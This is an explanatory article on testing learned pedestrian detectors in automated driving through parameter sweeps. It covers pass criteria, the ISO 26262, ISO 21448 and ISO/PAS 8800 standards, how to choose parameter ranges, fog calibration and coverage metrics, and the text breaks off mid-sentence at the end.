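# Testing learned perception in automated driving by sweeping scenario parameters

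## What the safety standards ask of a learned detector

Automated vehicles sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, size and type, which the vehicle uses to plan its motion. Much of this software is learned. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled images of pedestrians, for example, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Nobody can tell from the millions of numerical weights in a learned perception component what it will do with a new image, so developers have to test it by running it. In a parameter sweep, they present a pedestrian to the detector, in simulation or in altered recordings, step conditions such as distance, fog and sun angle through chosen ranges, and record where the detector works and where it fails.

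Test results go into a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. Three documents from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, shape that argument: ISO 26262 on functional safety, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), and ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Automotive safety standards mostly let the manufacturer decide how to run a perception test, but they determine what kind of claim a test result can support. That depends first on what counts as a failure.

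### What counts as a failure

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class label, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a confidence threshold and discards every box below it. The tester compares the remaining boxes with reference boxes, which come from human labelling or from the simulator's record of where it placed each object. A matching algorithm pairs reported boxes with reference boxes. An unmatched reference box is a false negative, or miss, and an unmatched reported box is a false positive, or ghost.

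The pairing needs a measure of closeness. The usual one for image boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the reported box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Moving the reported box another 4 pixels to the right lowers the IoU to 0.48, which turns a detection into a miss under a common cut-off of 0.5. Other testers measure distance on the ground instead. In work with nuScenes, a public driving dataset, a typical cut-off is 2 metres between the true and reported centres. The two measures can disagree, because a box may fit the pedestrian's outline in the image almost perfectly while the system places the pedestrian 3 metres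 too far away.

A detector can fail on a visible pedestrian by returning no box, a box with the wrong class, a box in the wrong place, or a good box with too little confidence. A pass criterion defines which of these failures the tester will tolerate, and how much. The failure set is the set of all parameter values at which the component fails its criterion, so it depends on both the detector and the criterion. Some invented numbers for one pedestrian in increasing fog show how much the choice of criterion matters. Fog intensity is given on the scale of the tool that produces the fog, from 0 (none) to 1 (its strongest setting).

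| Fog intensity | Confidence | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Suppose the criterion is a confidence of at least 0.7. The detector then fails at a parameter value of 0.2 and at every higher value tested. This failure is monotonic because once the detector fails, it keeps failing. With a threshold of 0.4, it fails only at 0.5, which is also monotonic. With a threshold of 0.5, it fails at 0.2, recovers at 0.3 and 0.4, and fails again at 0.5. If the IoU must also reach 0.5, it fails at 0.4 too. The images and the network are the same throughout, but the criterion changes both the size and the shape of the failure set. A claim that a detector "has no non-monotonic failures" therefore means little without a stated criterion, and a developer who picks the threshold after seeing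 the results can largely determine whether the claim holds.

The class label raises a similar problem. If the detector reports a pedestrian as a cyclist, it passes under a criterion that accepts any class of vulnerable road user but fails under one that requires "pedestrian". The right criterion depends on how the planner uses the label. If the planner drives less cautiously around cyclists, the wrong label creates a risk. Otherwise, it may not matter much.

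Whether a missed detection counts as a failure can also depend on how long it lasts. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres per second, so at ten images a second it moves about 1.4 metres between images. A tester may count a miss in any single image as a failure, or only a run of, say, five. Counting single misses gives more failures, but the downstream tracking software would easily compensate for many of them.

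Computer vision researchers rank detectors by averages over a dataset, such as mean average precision. Such scores do not settle these choices, because a miss directly in front of the car counts as much as one on a distant pavement. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case to include at least the rates of misses and ghosts as evidence for perception performance. But a rate over a dataset doesn't show whether the detector fails on a particular pedestrian at a particular fog intensity, which is what a sweep must determine. Some researchers have proposed running the planner, or a formal model of safe driving, on both the true object list and the detector's list, and counting a failure when the detector's list permits an action that the true list rules out. This is closer to what safety requires, but the result depends on assumptions about the planner, so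 most sweeps judge only boxes, classes and confidence.

### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and AI elements

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the three documents. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) describes the aim of ISO 26262 as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Such malfunctions can result from a loose camera connector, a flipped bit in memory or a programming error.

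Under ISO 26262, engineers start with the whole vehicle. They list the hazardous events that a malfunction could produce and rate each for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4) and controllability (how easily people can still avert the harm, C0 to C3). A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with stricter development requirements at higher levels. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reprints the table. When S, E and C are all at least 1, the level depends on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum gives QM ("quality management"), which means that no ASIL requirement applies. A driverless car that fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street would plausibly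 rate S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D.

A learned detector can miss a pedestrian in fog without any malfunction: the camera and processor work, and the code runs as written. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because it is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and it guards only against departures from that function. It also requires that engineers can specify the function and check the product against the specification. They can do so only in part for a learned detector, since no list of features picks out all pedestrians and nothing else, and the training images are used in place of a full definition.

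ISO 21448 addresses this gap by covering hazards from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of technical performance, such as a sensor's limited range. It lists causes that include the inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions, and it names machine learning as a technique to which these causes are relevant. An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. This is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. In the fog example, the network's weakness on low-contrast figures is the insufficiency and the fog is the triggering condition. The missing box is an output insufficiency, and the car driving on is the hazardous behaviour at vehicle level.

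ISO distinguishes insufficiencies, such as a network's failure to detect pedestrians in fog, from the systematic design faults that ISO 26262 covers, because the two require different measures. It acknowledges that someone could interpret insufficiencies as systematic faults. This overlap in language may explain why engineers often call parameter sweeps over fog, distance and light "functional safety testing". Such sweeps serve mainly ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, since they vary the conditions around a system that is in working order.

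Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm warn that a component rated QM can still raise safety questions. Their example is a driver-assistance function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They rated its unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. A separate SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, and they traced one path to this hazard to a learning problem in the perception software. They assumed, without measuring it, that the remaining risk exceeded the acceptable limit. The example shows that such a hazard can exist despite a QM rating, but not how often this happens.

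Exposure counts towards the ASIL, so rare fog can lower a hazard's rating to QM (S3, E1 and C2 add up to 6). ISO 21448 does not let engineers set aside a hazardous behaviour at the first filter just because its conditions are rare. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, engineers may set it aside only if each hazard it can cause is either generally controllable or harmless. Engineers consider rarity later, when they compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion.

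The rest of ISO 21448 covers a system's life cycle in nine normative clauses. Engineers specify the function, identify hazards, and search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. They modify the system where necessary, plan and carry out tests on known and unknown scenarios, argue for release, and monitor the vehicles in the field. A parameter sweep can be used in two of these steps. In the search for triggering conditions, it can show that fog, until then only a "potential" triggering condition, makes the detector fail. In the evaluation of known scenarios, it serves to verify the sensing part. For unknown scenarios, Betschinske and colleagues report that the recommended methods include exploration in real traffic and long-term fleet testing.

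The split between known and unknown comes from a scheme that sorts scenarios into four areas. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set it out:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to evaluate and reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can change the system to address the known scenarios, but they must first find the unknown ones.

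A sweep over fog is hard to classify in this scheme. Suppose a developer tests fog intensities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the detector passes every time. Fog is then a known condition, and the six tested values are known to be harmless, at least for detection. But the detector might fail between 0.23 and 0.26. Because nobody has tested those values, the failure would be an unknown hazardous scenario inside a range that the safety case lists as known. Treating the whole range as known and harmless after six passes requires an assumption about how the detector behaves between the tested points, which the four areas do not supply.

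ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard needs. The document concentrates on machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to build a safety argument. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

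*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO/PAS 8800 fits with the older standards. At least one component of an AI system is normally an AI model, such as a trained network with its weights. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and the model, while ISO 26262 still covers a conventional component that only prepares the input, even when it is inside the AI system. ISO 21448 also applies to functions with complex sensors, so a camera-based pedestrian detector falls under all three standards.

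Safety requirements flow down from the vehicle to the AI system, as in any ISO 26262 project, but they can also flow back up. If the network cannot meet a requirement, because suitable training data is hard to find or the network generalises poorly, the engineers revise the system around it. They may add a second kind of sensor or restrict the conditions in which the function operates. Skoglund and colleagues list robustness testing among the test methods for AI systems. The tester disturbs the input and measures how well the model still performs, so a fog sweep is a robustness test. Sweeps relate mainly to the two newer documents, but not only to them, as the experiments by Skoglund and colleagues show. In an assessment under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together, they fed disturbed sensor signals to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. Their disturbances imitated sensor faults,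 though, whereas fog is ordinary weather.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the training data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) builds on it with procedures for collecting, labelling, selecting and maintaining the images. If a detector fails a fog test, these procedures should let the developer check whether the training set had enough images of pedestrians in fog.

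All three texts will change. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*) still applies. Part 1 of the new edition, the vocabulary, has reached a working draft, and the comment period on that draft closed on 3 March 2026. Other parts may be further along or further behind. In January 2024, *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, by the safety company UL, gave an early guess that the new edition would not appear before 2027.

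ISO 21448 is in its first edition, published in June 2022, which replaced a 2019 preliminary specification and widened the scope to all levels of driving automation. ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) now lists it as "to be revised". A second edition is on the committee's work programme, with a start date of 14 October 2025 according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, was marked for revision on 10 February 2026, after ISO abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it.

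### From a requirement to a test

ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the surroundings and a scenario as a sequence of scenes over time. Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses the road ahead of the car in fog." A logical scenario replaces the sentence with parameters and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, which engineers must do before they can run it.

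For the pedestrian crossing, six parameters will do.

| Parameter | Scale | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | metres from car to pedestrian | size of the pedestrian in the image |
| Ego speed (speed of the car under test) | km/h | motion blur, time left to react |
| Fog intensity | 0 to 0.5 | contrast, visibility of outlines |
| Sun elevation | degrees above the horizon | glare, shadows, overall light |
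| Clothing brightness | 0 (black) to 1 (white) | contrast with the background |
| Occlusion | hidden share of the body, 0 to 1 | number of visible pixels |

Where each parameter's range should end is a separate question. For fog, the upper limit here is 0.5, half the tool's strongest setting. Someone has to establish how this number relates to visibility in metres before using it to draw conclusions about real fog.

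The path from requirement to test starts with the hazard: the car hits a crossing pedestrian because it does not brake. Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It then needs about 16 metres to stop. If half a second passes between the image and the full force of the brakes, the car travels another 7 metres in the meantime. The detector must therefore report the pedestrian at 23 metres at the latest, and a cautious engineer would write 25 into the requirement. (These are round figures for illustration. Wet roads and slower brakes push the distance up.)

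A pass criterion makes the requirement testable. In this case, at 25 metres the detector must return a box with the class "pedestrian", a confidence of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5. This criterion must hold throughout the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the automated driving system is designed to operate. If the developer specifies the system for fog up to an intensity of 0.5, the criterion must hold at every intensity from 0 to 0.5. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 explicitly extends the hazard analysis beyond the ODD.

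Regulators sometimes do part of this work. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, describes in words a minimum set of tests for the sensors' field of view, such as tests with pedestrians and motorcycles near its edges. An independent technical service then chooses and varies the concrete values. Even this regulation does not specify the environmental conditions in detail.

The tester fixes five of the parameters: 25 metres, 50 km/h, the sun at 30 degrees, fairly dark clothing at 0.3, and no occlusion. The tester then varies the sixth, fog, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, which gives six concrete scenarios. Most such tests run in open loop, meaning that the car's path is set in advance and the next image stays the same even if the detector misses a pedestrian. In a closed loop, the planner would act on the detector's output, so later images would depend on whether the car had braked.

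The requirement covers every fog intensity up to 0.5, but the sweep tests only six. To account for the rest, engineers usually treat each tested value as representative of an equivalence class, a group of inputs that they expect to behave alike. The remedy for a failed test also depends on that expectation. If the detector fails only the test at 0.5, the obvious remedy is to restrict the ODD to fog of 0.4 or less. This works if failures are monotonic, but if the detector also fails between 0.23 and 0.26, the restricted ODD still contains that failure even though all five remaining tests pass.

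## How the range of each parameter is chosen

The fog tests described so far run from 0 to 0.5, but the upper limit has not yet been justified. Developers can base such a limit on the operational design domain, recorded data, sensor physics, expert analysis of what could go wrong, or official test procedures. Projects usually combine these. Each approach also affects how many tests use mild values near zero.

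### The operational design domain

The ODD specification is the obvious first source for the ranges, since the pass criterion has to hold throughout the ODD. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats a specification as a finite list of statements, each of which gives the acceptable values of one attribute of the surroundings. In his example, the system may operate only on motorways, only in the absence of pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Road type takes a value from a short list, the presence of pedestrians is true or false, and speed is a real number. A tester can take a speed range of 0 to 60 km/h directly from this list.

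Shakeri describes the range as speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but his formula includes only speeds below 60. This leaves it unclear whether the range includes a car at exactly 60 km/h, the value a tester would most likely pick.

One weakness is that developers choose the limits of each range themselves. Standards such as ISO 34503 list the attributes to consider, including weather, but do not set the limits. A developer can write "visibility of at least 100 metres" into the specification without giving a reason. If the reason was that the detector failed at 90 metres, the range is based on the results of the tests it is supposed to define.

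Setting a separate limit for each condition also does not account for how conditions combine. Thick fog and a speed of 50 km/h may each be within their limits, although a sensible planner would slow down in such fog. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that the operational design domain (ODD) describes where a vehicle may drive, but not what it must be able to do there. They cross ODD conditions with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of test scenarios. In their lane-change example, the smallest acceptable gap in traffic grows in rain, darkness and fog, so the pass threshold changes as the tester sweeps the weather range.

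### Recorded traffic and weather

A developer can instead choose the range from the conditions that occur on the road. Suppose a weather station near the planned route reports visibility every hour for a year, which gives 8,760 readings. The figures below are invented.

| Visibility below | Share of hours | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 3% | 263 |
| 500 m | 1% | 88 |
| 250 m | 0.3% | 26 |
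| 100 m | 0.1% | 9 |

The developer then cuts the distribution at a percentile. If the range leaves out the foggiest 1% of hours, it ends at a visibility of 500 metres. If it leaves out only the foggiest 0.1%, it ends at 100 metres. The data provide no basis for choosing between these cuts. The 100-metre limit is also based on only nine readings, perhaps from two or three mornings, so another year of records could change it considerably. Even the hours omitted by the 0.1% cut are not negligible. If 10,000 cars each drive 1,000 hours a year, regardless of the weather, they will together spend 10,000 hours a year in fog thicker than the tests cover.

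Separate percentiles for fog, speed and sun angle have the same problem as separate ODD statements. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, avoid it by deriving the whole ODD from recorded combinations of conditions. Each distinct recorded combination becomes an anchor point. A new combination x receives a local affinity αᵢ(x) from every anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance, along a bell curve. The overall affinity is

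α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

For two nearby anchors with local affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The combination belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold using recorded conditions held back from the construction, so that the probability of a new condition of the same kind falling outside is at most a chosen value, the false-exclusion budget. This budget serves the same purpose as the percentile, and someone still has to choose it.

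The method was tested, with a budget of 10%, on an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct ODD was already known. Over 99% of the test conditions inside the derived ODD were also inside the known one. But the derived ODD included only 59% of the test conditions in the known ODD for the vertical part of the system, where it was built from 622,110 recorded states, and 46% for the horizontal part. The recordings did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

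In another experiment, they deliberately excluded one region of conditions. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses the data, wrongly included 55% of test points from that region. Their method included 4%, and about 0.6% when they also supplied points from the region as counterexamples. For a single parameter, the convex hull is the interval from the lowest to the highest recorded value, which is the range a sweep normally uses.

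Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes dangerous conditions that were recorded and omits harmless ones that were not. For example, if operators kept a test fleet off the road on foggy mornings, the ODD derived from its data would include very little fog.

### Sensor physics

ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, treats perception disturbances separately from those in traffic and vehicle control. For perception, engineers use their knowledge of how each sensor measures to work out what can weaken, distort or block the signal of a camera, radar or lidar, and how strongly. They can therefore derive ranges for conditions that no traffic record contains.

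Engineers can use a pedestrian's height in the image to set the maximum test distance. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 1,700/d pixels tall at a distance of d metres, or 68 pixels at 25 metres and 17 pixels at 100 metres. If the engineers think the detector needs at least 20 pixels, the distance range ends at 85 metres. The camera's field of view similarly limits the sun elevations used to test direct glare. If the view extends 20 degrees above the horizon, the sun can appear in the image only at elevations below 20 degrees.

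Other engineers can check this kind of reasoning, which is an advantage over a bare percentile, but it covers only the light that reaches the sensor. A network's confidence may not fall steadily even though fog lowers contrast steadily. In the invented results for one pedestrian given earlier, confidence rose again between intensities of 0.2 and 0.3, which can happen even if contrast falls throughout. An engineer who reasons from the signal looks for the point where too little of it is left, and that point is always at the severe end of the range.

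### Triggering conditions and camera noise factors

Under ISO 21448, engineers also search for triggering conditions by asking specialists what could expose a weakness in the system. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn such knowledge about cameras into test conditions. The method starts from an earlier catalogue of thirty noise factors, which are recurring causes of a degraded camera signal. The catalogue has five groups: manufacturing variation, change over time, usage, environment, and interaction with other parts of the vehicle.

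The procedure has three stages. In the first, engineers keep the 22 factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and discard those that only delay or drop images. They give each factor a few discrete states. For example, a sensor is either misaligned or not, and lens scratches are "normal", "low" or "high". In the second stage, they list all combinations of states within each group of factors and remove the contradictory ones. The six factors in the usage group give 144 combinations, of which 108 remain. The other four groups have 72, 36, 24 and 12 combinations left.

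The last stage links the rows to a safety requirement. In Shahbeigi and colleagues' example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing and the conditions of a given row apply. Freely combining the rows of all five grids would produce more than 80 million cases, and the researchers leave selecting the most critical ones to future work.

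This is a position paper. Its expert consultation is hypothetical, and nobody ran a detector on the grid. The 22 factors don't include fog; the environmental group contains sensor saturation, extreme temperature and low illumination. Omitting fog is defensible because the paper deals with faults and degradation of the camera, while fog lies between the camera and the scene. But a developer who used the table as a complete list of triggering conditions would never test the fog range. The table's states also aren't numbers, so someone has to decide how many scratches count as "low" before anyone can run that test.

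### Limits set by regulators and rating bodies

Official test procedures give numbers for some parameters, but few for weather. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. For a maximum speed of 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. For weather that shortens the detection range, the regulation only requires the manufacturer to explain how the system detects the reduction and compensates for it.

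The pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127, the 2024 American rule on automatic emergency braking, use car speeds from 10 to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. Testers run them in daylight and in darkness, but not in rain or snow, or when fog or smoke affects visibility.

Before 2026, Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European consumers, ran its main pedestrian-crossing tests at car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 5 km/h. Its protocol required dry weather and a horizontal visibility of more than 1 km, which excluded fog, since meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km. For 2026, Euro NCAP reorganised its rating into four stages, from safe driving to post-crash safety, and added variations of the standard crash-avoidance tests.

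Official tests are run in clear weather because a rating or an approval has to come out the same on different days and at different laboratories, and natural fog varies. The official ranges therefore reflect what testers can reproduce, so a developer can take a speed range from them but needs another source for a fog range.

The newest UN rules are even less specific. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries bound by the underlying agreement on 30 July and gave them six months to respond. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object.

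The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A guidance document to accompany the drafts is unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible working party discussed a revised version in September 2026 and had earlier expected a vote in March.

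The European Commission's regulation on automated driving similarly supplements the official tests with the manufacturer's documentation on the relevant scenarios. Regulators are returning the choice of ranges to developers, who must then justify it in the safety case.

### From fog intensity to visibility in metres

Weather records and ODD specifications give visibility in metres, so the tester has to convert the tool's fog intensity to a visibility distance before comparing them. In CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, fog density runs from 0 to 100, but visibility also depends on separate settings for where the fog begins and how it thins out with height.

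The standard link is the extinction coefficient σ, which measures how much light the fog removes per metre. In daylight and uniform fog, the contrast between a dark object and the sky at the horizon falls exponentially with distance d:

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−σd)

Here C₀ is the contrast without fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Setting e^(−σV) = 0.05 gives

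V = ln(20)/σ ≈ 3.0/σ

Some texts define visibility using a 2% contrast threshold instead of 5%. This gives V ≈ 3.9/σ, which makes the calculated visibility 30% higher for the same fog, so a safety case should state which threshold it uses.

To calibrate a tool's fog intensity setting, the tester can place a black panel in the simulated scene, 25 metres from the camera and against the horizon. Suppose the panel's contrast is 0.80 without fog and 0.38 at an intensity of 0.5. Then the extinction coefficient is σ = ln(0.80/0.38)/25 ≈ 0.030 per metre, and the visibility is about 100 metres. If σ grows in proportion to the intensity, which the tester must check, the tester can calculate the visibility at any other intensity from these two measurements.

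| Fog intensity | σ (per metre) | Visibility | Contrast left at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 1,000 m | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 500 m | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 250 m | 74% |
| 0.3 | 0.018 | 167 m | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.024 | 125 m | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 100 m | 47% |

The range from 0 to 0.5 is justified on this scale because it covers all but the foggiest 0.1% of hours in the invented weather record. If the developer had left out the foggiest 1% instead, the range would have ended at 0.1. Another tool might reach σ = 0.2 at its strongest setting, in which case a setting of 0.5 would give a visibility of 30 metres and leave 8% of the contrast at 25 metres. Two developers using different tools could therefore both report that their detectors passed "up to 0.5" after testing them in very different fog.

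The law can show that a range is too short. German traffic rules allow driving at up to 50 km/h when fog cuts visibility below 50 metres. A visibility of 50 metres corresponds to an intensity of 1 in the calibrated tool. A developer who wants the car to keep driving in such fog needs at least twice the range.

The tester has to measure contrast at more than one distance, because some tools lay a uniform white haze over the image. If that haze leaves 47% of the contrast at every distance, the formula gives a visibility of 100 metres for a panel at 25 metres and 200 metres for a panel at 50. No single visibility describes such an image, and distant pedestrians come out too clear compared with near ones. The tester also has to measure brightness before the camera software adjusts it, since that adjustment changes contrast. The formula is unreliable at night, because the headlights light up the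 fog. Even a well-calibrated tool matches real fog only in contrast, and it may leave out blur or droplets on the lens that a network might react to.

### Mild fog and thick fog

At the mild end of the calibrated scale, visibility drops from unlimited at setting 0 to 500 metres at 0.1. Two-thirds of the foggy hours in the invented record fall between these settings, but the six-test sweep has no test there.

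Expert analysis tends to make this worse. Of the 22 noise factors that Shahbeigi and colleagues tabulate, 14 have only a normal and a degraded state. For lens scratches they include an intermediate state, but they define "low" scratches as tolerable for AI perception and "high" ones as impairing object detection. These levels are therefore defined by the effect that the test was meant to measure. A tester who ran every row of the grid would still examine low scratches, but one who could run only the most critical rows would presumably drop the low-scratch rows first.

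The preference for severe values makes sense if failures are monotonic, because a pass at 0.5 then implies a pass at every lower intensity, and a test at 0.05 would add no information. Anyone who doubts that failures are monotonic can't use this argument to skip the mild values.

Parameter values can instead be sampled according to how often they occur in operation. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that learned systems need statistical tests because engineers cannot repair a single wrong answer as they would fix a bug in ordinary code. His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

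Wiesbrock divides the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into classes and gives each class a probability. Meteorological tables provide the frequencies of fog, heavy rain and strong wind. The modeller adds dependencies, for instance that fog is more likely in the morning and evening, and an algorithm computes joint probabilities that preserve the recorded frequencies. The tester then draws test cases at random from this model. Wiesbrock's worked example is a self-driving train, but he intends the method for learned systems in general.

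The table shows how three plans would distribute 1,000 tests across fog values from 0 to 0.5 if the invented weather record were accurate. The last column covers only hours with visibility below 1 km.

| Fog intensity | Spread evenly | By frequency | By frequency, foggy hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 100 | 971 | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 690 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 200 | 7 | 241 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 600 | 2 | 69 |

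If fog levels are sampled only by how often they occur, nearly all the tests have no fog. Wiesbrock samples separately within each group of people, because a train may miss people with dark skin more often than the requirement allows and still meet the requirement on average. The last column applies the same method to fog, so mild fog gets the most tests and thick fog still gets a few dozen.

Weighting by frequency depends on how finely the modeller divides the conditions. Wiesbrock's weather model has a single class for fog, next to "clear", "dusty" and "very dusty", and in his railway example he draws values evenly from within a class. If a tester treated all fog from 0.05 to 0.5 as one class and drew evenly from it, only about 111 of 1,000 foggy tests would fall between 0.05 and 0.1, instead of the 690 that weighting by frequency would give. Wiesbrock would keep refining the classes until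 the failure rate is about equal throughout each one, but he concedes that with realistic resources hardly anyone can do this systematically.

Unlike a sweep, frequency sampling estimates the average failure rate over all driving. By one of Wiesbrock's formulas, about 1,540 random tests suffice to estimate a failure rate of around 1% to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence. Suppose the detector always fails at intensities between 0.23 and 0.26. If the two hours in a thousand with intensities from 0.2 to 0.5 are spread evenly across that range, these failures add 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate, far too little to notice in such an estimate.

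Even when both ends of the range are fixed, the scale used to space the tests affects which mild conditions are tested. The original six tests increase intensity in equal steps. A tester working in metres might instead halve the visibility each time, from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125 metres, which gives intensities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With 0 and 0.5 added, this plan also has six tests, but it includes very light fog at 0.05 and skips 0.3. Either plan could appear in a safety case as "fog, 0 to 0.5, six tests".

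## What coverage of a parameter space measures

A coverage criterion replaces a phrase such as "fog, 0 to 0.5, six tests" with a number. The tester divides the parameter space into a finite list of items and counts how many of them at least one test has hit:

coverage = items hit / items on the list

The items can be stretches of a range, single values or combinations of values, and most criteria differ only in that choice. A suite has the same coverage whether the detector finds the pedestrian in every test or in none, so a coverage figure means little without the test results.

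### Bins

The simplest item is a bin, an interval within one parameter's range. ASAM, an association that publishes technical standards for the car industry, maintains OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language for describing driving scenarios. The *Coverage* chapter of the language's specification provides a notation for bins, and version 2.2.0, dated 19 March, still has such a chapter (ASAM, 2026). The tester specifies a quantity, its range and the bin width. A speed range of 10 to 130 km/h with a width of 10 gives 12 bins, and the fog range of 0 to 0.5 with a width of 0.1 gives five. Bin coverage is the number of bins that contain at least one test value, divided by the total number of bins.

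ASAM describes this grade but doesn't specify how to calculate it, so two tools may grade the same tests differently, for example in how they treat values at the edges of bins. Foretellix, which makes a test tool based on the language, excludes the upper limit of every bin, so a fog intensity of 0.2 belongs to the bin from 0.2 to 0.3. Under that rule, the tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 fill the five fog bins. Unless the tool makes an exception for the last value, the test at 0.5, the thickest fog in the plan, falls outside all of them and adds nothing to the grade.

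One test fills a whole bin. If the detector fails between 0.23 and 0.26, the test at 0.2 still passes and fills the bin from 0.2 to 0.3. The grade is 100%, which guarantees only that the tester ran at least one value in each bin. ASAM's notation also lets the tester require a minimum number of hits, such as 50 per bin. But repeated values count as separate hits, so 50 tests at exactly 0.2 meet the requirement.

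The grade also depends on the width of the bins, which a project can change without editing the original scenario file. With two fog bins of 0.25 each, two tests are enough to reach 100%. If the tester specifies no bins for a quantity with many possible values, the default in the specification is five: the minimum, the maximum and three in between. The grade also depends on when the tool records the value, which is at the end of the scenario unless the tester names another event. By then the car may be 5 metres from the pedestrian, although the requirement concerns detection at 25 metres.

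### Several parameters at once

The pedestrian crossing has six parameters. A tester can compute the bin coverage of each one separately and take an average, as Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, do with their Scenario Coverage Index (SCI):

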